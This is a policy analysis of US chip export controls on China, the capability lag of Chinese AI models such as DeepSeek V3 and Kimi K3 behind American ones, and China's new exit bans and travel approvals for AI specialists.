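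The starting figure deserves some caution because it seems to come from Jensen Huang, who was arguing that the controls had failed. He said in Taipei in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen to 50 per cent from nearly 95 per cent in early 2021, which was well before the controls began. There is better evidence that Chinese developers used to depend on foreign chips. Epoch AI looked at about 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware.

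A fall in Nvidia's share was also almost inevitable once Washington banned its best products. Chinese makers could gain share in a market short of chips without replacing the computing power it had lost. They appear to have gained share and replaced some of that computing power. Huawei's production is expected to nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but Chinese buyers still pay about three times last year's price for H200 servers.

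Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70 per cent of core components at home within ten years. CXMT was founded in 2016, Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022. But American sanctions on Huawei began in 2019 and probably explain some of the later effort.

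The older policy did not provide customers for domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software while they could buy Nvidia's A100. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes official support for domestic AI chips as a response to the American restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, but calls this a correlation.

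Both the American controls and Chinese policy seem to have contributed to the shift away from Nvidia. When Washington relaxed the controls to allow sales of the H20 and the H200, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government held back purchases. So by 2025 Beijing was protecting its chipmakers even from American products that Washington was willing to sell. It might have been less willing to do so without the controls, which had shown how easily the supply could stop and had given Huawei time to improve.

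Another test would compare AI chips with products that China subsidises but the United States does not restrict, such as older kinds of chips for cars and appliances. If Chinese makers gained ground just as quickly there, the controls would explain little of their success in AI chips. Changes in which chips developers use for training would also be more informative than sales figures, since Beijing can push companies to buy Ascend chips but can't easily make them train their best models on those chips.

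Most likely, the controls on finished chips increased demand for Chinese ones, while the controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held back supply. Huang's argument is strongest against a policy that bans AI chips but lets China buy everything it needs to make them. The United States followed something close to that policy for HBM until December 2024, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile it.

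The controls have also changed what Huawei works on. Because SMIC can't print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside the controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan an Ascend with stacked circuits until 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

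### Forecasts for 2027

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times, measured by peak 4-bit speed. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 would be twice as fast as the 950, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster with its new generation. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter controls and competes with Chinese developers, but the forecast is consistent with Epoch AI's work.

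These forecasts depend on HBM remaining Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 70 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2027, although Cambricon, Alibaba and others will be competing for it. Huawei could exceed the forecasts if it sells more chips with slower memory or smuggles more HBM. Epoch AI tested an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it can get at home. Even then, Huawei's output reached only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

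Forecasts of China's total computing power depend on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by a research firm that specialises in China, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. If Washington strictly enforces the rental and smuggling controls and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead doubles in 2027 from 6 times to 12. This doubling implies that China would lose about half of its expected computing power, which fits Grunewald's estimate of how much is smuggled or rented.

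Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely. There are signs of stricter enforcement. On 23 November, for example, BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. By 2030 Chinese production matters more. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium Group projects an American lead of 17 times if China struggles to expand its chip production, but only 5 times if it succeeds. CXMT's HBM production will give an early indication of which is more likely, since the wafers it starts this winter will determine how many 950DTs Huawei can finish by the summer of 2027.

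## What the controls have done to Chinese AI models

Chinese companies have about 10 to 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but their best models are only months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to the gap between Chinese and American models.

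Government tests give similar results. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking skills, found recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap with American models to weeks. American companies then released stronger models. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a lag of up to nine months. On 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model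 had matched an American closed model within 93 days. Estimates of the lag in late 2026 therefore range from about three to nine months.

### How the lag is calculated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known results.

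*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), used this method to give Kimi K3 an unofficial score of about 155.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months before K3, scored slightly lower, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before K3, scored higher. K3's lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

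These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Chinese developers may take longer than that to reach the present American level, and scaling01 projected that they would need about nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents, scaling01 found K3 less than two months behind. Other analysts report the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). A percentage can't be converted into time, and an easy test makes any two good models look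 close. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of tests for every year, because each test reflects the period in which it was made.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The average four-month lag in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on the ECI. At the long-run American pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured from September 2024, 8 points would take about seven months. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost 9 points ahead of the best Chinese model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released after K3, scored 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, about 10 points more than K3's unofficial score. So the gap in capability has barely changed in a year, and the lag in months shrank largely because American models were improving faster.

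### What the lag leaves out

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, nearly five months before Moonshot announced K3. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

The lag also doesn't measure how much computing power a model needs to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 says it generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model, and runs them more slowly.

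Some developers train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" between its K3 model and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

K3's standing varies greatly by field. It led a ranking for building web pages, but on research-level mathematics it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. British and American officials also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

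### Signs of a chip shortage

A developer without enough chips would have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments, ration its service or delay releases. The clearest evidence concerns training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025. OpenAI had used about five times as many for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Even Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max probably took fewer operations than GPT-4. Chinese developers were more than two and a half years behind in the size of their training runs, but only about seven months behind in their models' scores.

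More computing power doesn't always produce a better model. xAI used nearly 90 times as many operations for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, and Grok 3 scored slightly lower. But DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained less. Moonshot staff told Reddit users in November 2025 that they trained on Nvidia's H800s and that American developers had more and better chips.

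Experiments are harder to observe because companies rarely publish the ones that fail. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

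Several Chinese AI companies have rationed computing power. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for a time in February 2025 because its servers were full. That November, Alibaba's chief executive told investors that it couldn't add servers fast enough to meet customers' orders. Tencent said it would spend less than planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips, and was keeping many of its chips for its own products. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that a shortage of high-end computing power limited its service for the Pro version. American companies have also had to limit usage when demand was high, so rationing alone doesn't prove that the controls are responsible. Tencent's statement is stronger evidence because the company had the money but couldn't buy enough chips.

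Delays are the most ambiguous sign of the controls' effect. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2 but took another 16 months to release V4. Part of the delay reportedly came from a failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them, so China's policy may have contributed to the delay as much as the US controls did.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1, a version trained to reason through problems before answering, in January 2025. The two models made many people doubt that the controls were working.

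DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The work took 2.788 million chip-hours, about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 and used 512 H800s.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3. According to DeepSeek's own report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

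The training run was still remarkably cheap. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Developers estimate the operations needed for training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If V3 had used all of its parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed the record of each conversation that the chip keeps in memory.

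People often credit these methods to scarcity, and the best example is how DeepSeek dealt with the H800's slow links. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, and arranged the work so that data moved while the other units calculated. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do this. But mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic save money for any developer, and American developers use them too.

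### Kimi K3 and the traces of Blackwell

V3 shows what a Chinese developer could do with chips it could buy legally, but K3 may not have been trained only on such chips. After Moonshot announced K3, a senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using more of them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc reports that the official did not coordinate this statement with the Commerce Department. Renting chips in Thailand was legal at the time, so only the first alleged act would have been an offence. The financing filings that Moonshot disputes also point to banned Nvidia servers inside China, but they don't show that Moonshot trained K3 on them.

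In November researchers reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A published model can contain clues to the hardware its developer had in mind. For example, Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, which Nvidia's previous generation can't, so a developer that stores a model in this format probably expects it to run on Blackwell or similar chips. This wouldn't show where the developer trained the model, or on what chips. The developer may have foreign customers who own Blackwell chips, and it could have legally rented some abroad.

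If the accusations against Moonshot are true, K3 says more about gaps in enforcement than about what Chinese developers can do without banned chips.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work.

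Distillation saves computing power because the model learns from existing answers instead of finding them through reinforcement learning, which can take many attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A version trained on answers from R1 solved 73 per cent. The paper added that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so distillation is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

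Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3 million of them to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Reuters, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models to build competing models.

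Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit greater efficiency. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. Increased distillation could explain this, but so could training for the tests or the general advantage of following methods that others have already worked out.

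### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before them. Legal sales, smuggling and rental have also kept the controls from ever applying in full.

Limited funding is another possible explanation for the lag. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April 2026 that both the controls and a lack of capital were holding Chinese developers back. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, which also argues that China emphasizes efficiency and putting AI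 to use more than the US does. Some of the lag might therefore exist even without the controls. But the controls also affect spending, as Tencent's case shows, and investors have less reason to fund a company that can't get chips.

Published studies measure China's lag in AI models or in chips, but neither measurement directly shows how many months of the lag the controls caused. Interpretations differ according to which evidence people consider most important.

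### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls argue that they take effect with a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in January 2025, writing that DeepSeek's chips were a mix of ones that Washington had not yet banned and ones that had probably been smuggled. On this view, China's 2024 and 2025 models were trained on chips that the controls had failed to stop, and the gap will grow as American companies train on many more new chips. Somala and Bye think the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of expanding (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026), which gives this view some support.

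According to Rhodium Group, timing matters so much to Anthropic and many of Washington's China hawks because they think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. The main evidence against their prediction of a widening gap is that, three years after the H800 ban, the gap in capability is about the same and the lag in months is shorter. They can reasonably blame smuggling and rentals, but their prediction is hard to disprove because they gave no date for it.

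Jensen Huang says the controls have failed, because Chinese developers have kept up while Nvidia has lost its Chinese customers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model strengthened this view. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", that the model had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months. But a small gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since without them China might have been closer still, or ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 might reflect American technology, through distillation and smuggled chips. Huang's view is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese companies say about shortages and what they pay for H200s.

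Lennart Heim argued in 2025 that the controls would restrict how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is. A developer can gather enough chips for one impressive training run and still not have enough to serve hundreds of millions of people or run large numbers of AI agents. The rationing at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek is consistent with his argument. But the small training runs suggest that the controls affect training too, and Lin's complaint shows that training and serving users compete for the same chips. Developers can get around part of the problem by publishing their models so that foreign companies can run them on those companies' own chips. This spreads Chinese models abroad, but it doesn't give Alibaba more chips for its customers in China. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according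 to Cloutier and colleagues.

The November rule on rented chips should be a better test. If BIS enforces it and smuggling falls, Chinese models released in late 2027 will be the first whose developers had to rely mainly on Chinese chips and licensed foreign ones. If the controls take effect after a delay, those models should be more than 10 ECI points behind. If the controls mainly restrict use, scores may not suffer, while prices rise and companies ration access more tightly.

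## China's limits on AI specialists leaving the country

China has two separate restrictions that can stop AI specialists from leaving the country, and news reports often confuse them. Regulations in force since 15 September 2026 let ministries bar citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving. Officials also require some senior AI staff to get approval before going abroad, even if they have broken no rules. The government has not published this approval requirement, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

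### The published regulations

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the regulations on 29 June and Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). They have 19 articles, mostly about travel warnings, visas and the agencies that help people travel or emigrate. Article 4 lists three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen. The official text, Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), gives these terms:

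| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
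| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None stated |

The technology ground is the one most likely to affect AI specialists, and its wording is broad. Its list of rules is open-ended, finishing with "or other regulations" in Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The harm only has to be possible. The article doesn't require a court or regulator to have punished the person first, so a ministry can apparently decide for itself that a breach took place.

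An engineer can break these rules without shipping anything. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advises companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, conversations or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou might explain a controlled chip-design method to a prospective employer in California over a video call. If the commerce ministry decided that the call was an unlicensed export and a possible threat to China's technological security, it could ban the engineer from leaving the country.

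Song and Guan stress that nobody can be stopped from leaving under Article 4 just because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, reads the article more broadly. Its *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) describes the article as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. The Chinese text supports Song and Guan, but their reading gives engineers limited protection because the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2013 is still in force. That law lets State Council departments stop anyone whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests, even without a breach.

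Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and how to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Song and Guan write that the notice comes before the ban, but the article sets no deadline. Some people may therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, where border officers pass on what the deciding authority has instructed them to say.

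The regulations have no appeal procedure of their own, but under China's general administrative law, a person can ask a ministry to reconsider its decision and then go to court. Challenging a ban is difficult for someone who doesn't know the reasons for it, and a ministry worried about technology leaks can easily cite national security to withhold them.

Article 3 separately allows border officers to question travellers about the purpose of a trip, ask for documents and electronic data, and refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. Officers could stop an engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but was travelling to a job interview, without needing a decision from a ministry.

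Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. CISTEC notes that the 2013 law separately lets the authorities stop foreigners suspected in criminal cases, which could include export-control cases, from leaving China. Taiwan's government has warned that Taiwanese chip and technology workers on the mainland face a greater risk of exit restrictions. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that they had no need to worry.

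China restricts companies as well as individuals. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, outbound investment rules in force since 1 July cover sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging foreign training when prohibited exports are involved. A company that moved its research team to Singapore could break these rules even if each member was free to travel.

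### The unpublished approval requirement

Beijing has long limited foreign travel by executives of state companies and researchers in sensitive fields. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, the limits also covered nuclear scientists and sometimes extended to relatives. Many public employers also hold their employees' passports and return them only for approved trips. The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that local governments were applying this practice to more schoolteachers.

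An employee whose employer holds their passport can't travel abroad, even if no authority has issued an exit ban. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval process from an exit ban, which border officers enforce only after a competent authority has imposed it. Such a ban applies even to someone who has their employer's permission to travel.

The practice had reached private AI companies by early 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The restrictions had become more formal by 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval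 before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The requirement applied to people whom officials considered strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that senior researchers were asked to give their passports to their employers.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the permission requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two people told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several specialists, and Beijing plans to add more people to its list. Another summary, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), notes that this is not a blanket travel ban and that it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of all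 restricted specialists.

The evidence for the approval requirement is fairly good but comes from few sources. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) states that the agency could not immediately verify the May report. Most other articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't make the story more certain. The reports from 2025 came from other news organisations, and the requirement resembles long-standing practice in the state sector. The claim about families is less certain because it depends on Bloomberg alone. No public source shows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

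The legal basis for the approvals is also unclear. Article 4 allows bans on people who have broken rules, but it does not mention advance permission or relatives. Officials could cite the broad security power in the 2013 law or work through employers. An AI company in China depends on official goodwill for many things, including permission to buy American chips, so its managers have good reason to cooperate.

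### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can do research, build websites and carry out other tasks with little supervision. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025 and raised money from American investors before moving the company to Singapore. At the end of the year, Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion.

Although Manus had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the company's sale complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC. The new regulations did not exist yet, so any formal ban must have had another legal basis.

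In April China ordered the parties to undo the sale of Manus to Meta. 黃 reports that Meta has since begun separating its operations and data systems from those of Manus. The companies can reverse the change of ownership and divide their servers, but Meta's staff will keep what they learned from Manus while the companies worked together.

The reported exit ban would have given Beijing leverage over the founders that it lacked over the company. Chinese officials couldn't easily seize a Singaporean company's software or order Meta to return it. But founders who visit China or have family there have a strong personal reason to cooperate with its regulators.

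Bloomberg's sources said the case increased official concern about losing technology and talent. But there is no evidence that it led directly to the travel approvals, some of which began earlier. In the Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026), the consultancy Trivium called the September regulations another sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of important technology.

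### Where Chinese AI researchers study and work

The best-known figures on AI talent come from MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. For 2019, it randomly sampled 175 papers with 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for origin and recorded where the author worked.

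| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Few foreign AI researchers work in China. If nearly everyone in the sample who worked there also took their first degree there, the share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China rose from about 38 per cent in 2019 (11 ÷ 29) to about 60 per cent in 2022 (28 ÷ 47). China was also producing more top researchers.

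The United States did better among the most successful researchers. MacroPolo also looked at researchers whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 per cent of submissions. In 2022, 57 per cent of these researchers worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China.

These figures end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and may miss some of the most valuable researchers, who work at companies that no longer publish much. A larger Chinese share could also mean that Chinese researchers were submitting more papers to the conference.

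Few Chinese researchers working in America had moved back, even as the share of researchers working in China grew. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 Chinese researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been working at American institutions. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. An older study by CSET found that about 90 per cent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017.

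Much of the growth in China seems to have come from people who never left. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied the 223 people listed as authors on five DeepSeek papers. They found career data for 201 of them in publication records. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had been at an American institution, most for only a year.

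An author list doesn't show who made the most important contributions, and publication records can miss a degree or a job. Even so, DeepSeek had evidently built a strong team mainly from people trained in China. Foreign companies might now want to recruit them, which helps explain why Beijing began with companies like DeepSeek.

### American visas as a reason to return

American policy has pushed some Chinese researchers towards careers at home. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to Chinese institutions that support the country's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its effort to use civilian technology for military purposes. CSET estimated that the order would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. President Biden left the order in force.

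American policy has since been harder to predict. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August Trump was talking about welcoming 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Students already in the United States could generally change to an H-1B without their employer paying the fee, so the fee was a greater obstacle to hiring engineers directly from China.

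Criminal investigations also discouraged people from staying in the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against several university scientists. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Far fewer left, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

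It is hard to say how many researchers returned because of these policies. China now has well-funded AI companies and good universities, where returning researchers can work with many former classmates, and some would have gone back regardless of American policy. Carnegie's findings suggest that American policy has had little effect on researchers with established careers in the United States. Visa rules probably matter more for students deciding where to do a doctorate or take a first job.

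### What the limits are likely to do

Beijing's strongest reason for restricting travel is that much of the knowledge needed to build an AI model isn't written down. DeepSeek published its methods, but its engineers also know which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. A rival that hires a few of them could save months. Sastry and colleagues noted that skilled people are harder to measure than chips, but Beijing has partly avoided this problem by restricting individuals it already knows to be important.

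Requiring approval for travel could slow this kind of loss for a few years. The requirement makes it harder for engineers to visit prospective employers, and if their spouses and children also need permission, the family can't leave without officials knowing. But it doesn't stop remote interviews or paid online advice, and it does nothing about the many Chinese researchers already abroad.

The limits have probably harmed research collaboration only modestly so far. Wired found that about 3 per cent of more than 5,000 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their models and papers online, so their researchers can share results without travelling. But researchers who can't travel miss the informal conversations at conferences, where people learn what their competitors are trying and what hasn't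 worked. This loss will grow if Beijing extends the approval requirement to more junior researchers.

Early emigration could be a bigger problem for China. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may have to decide at the start of their careers whether to stay or leave. A 22-year-old graduate can go abroad fairly easily for a doctorate, but after five years at DeepSeek might need government permission for a foreign holiday. The best engineers therefore have the strongest reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

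China offers researchers abroad money, laboratories and senior jobs if they return, but those who accept may find it hard to visit colleagues or children at school overseas. A policy meant to keep specialists in China could therefore discourage others from coming back. Of Carnegie's 100 researchers, 87 are still in America, so China has a lot to lose if more of them decide to stay there.

The Manus case showed founders that moving a company abroad after developing its technology in China may not let them sell it to an American buyer. Some will accept this and raise money at home. Others may start their companies abroad, before they have any Chinese technology that Beijing could claim. Foreign investors will also pay less for a start-up if they doubt they can sell it. The regulations alarmed foreign businesses and ordinary citizens as well, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens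 exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

The limits will probably help existing Chinese companies keep staff in the short term but make China less attractive over time to researchers who can work elsewhere. American visa policy could hide the second effect. If the United States makes it harder for Chinese graduates to enter, fewer will leave China even if more want to. Changes in the number going to Britain, Canada or Singapore would then be better evidence of this effect than changes in the number going to the United States.

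### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea also try to keep chip engineers from taking secrets abroad, mainly to China. In 2022 Taiwan made it a crime to pass "national core key technologies" to China or other foreign parties, with prison terms of five to twelve years. The first list of these technologies, issued in December 2023, had 22 entries, including know-how for making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

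Taiwan also requires some engineers to get approval before visiting mainland China, though not before visiting countries such as Japan or the United States. The rule covers people who work on the listed technologies with substantial government funding, and it still applies for three years after they stop. Going without approval can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly $60,000 to $300,000.

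South Korea relies more on contracts and the courts. Under a 2022 law, companies with designated strategic technologies can sign agreements with key specialists that restrict moves to foreign competitors. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the government for records of those specialists' trips abroad. Korean courts also enforce such agreements when the new employer is from a friendly country. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix engineer from working for the American company Micron until the non-compete period ended, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of violation.

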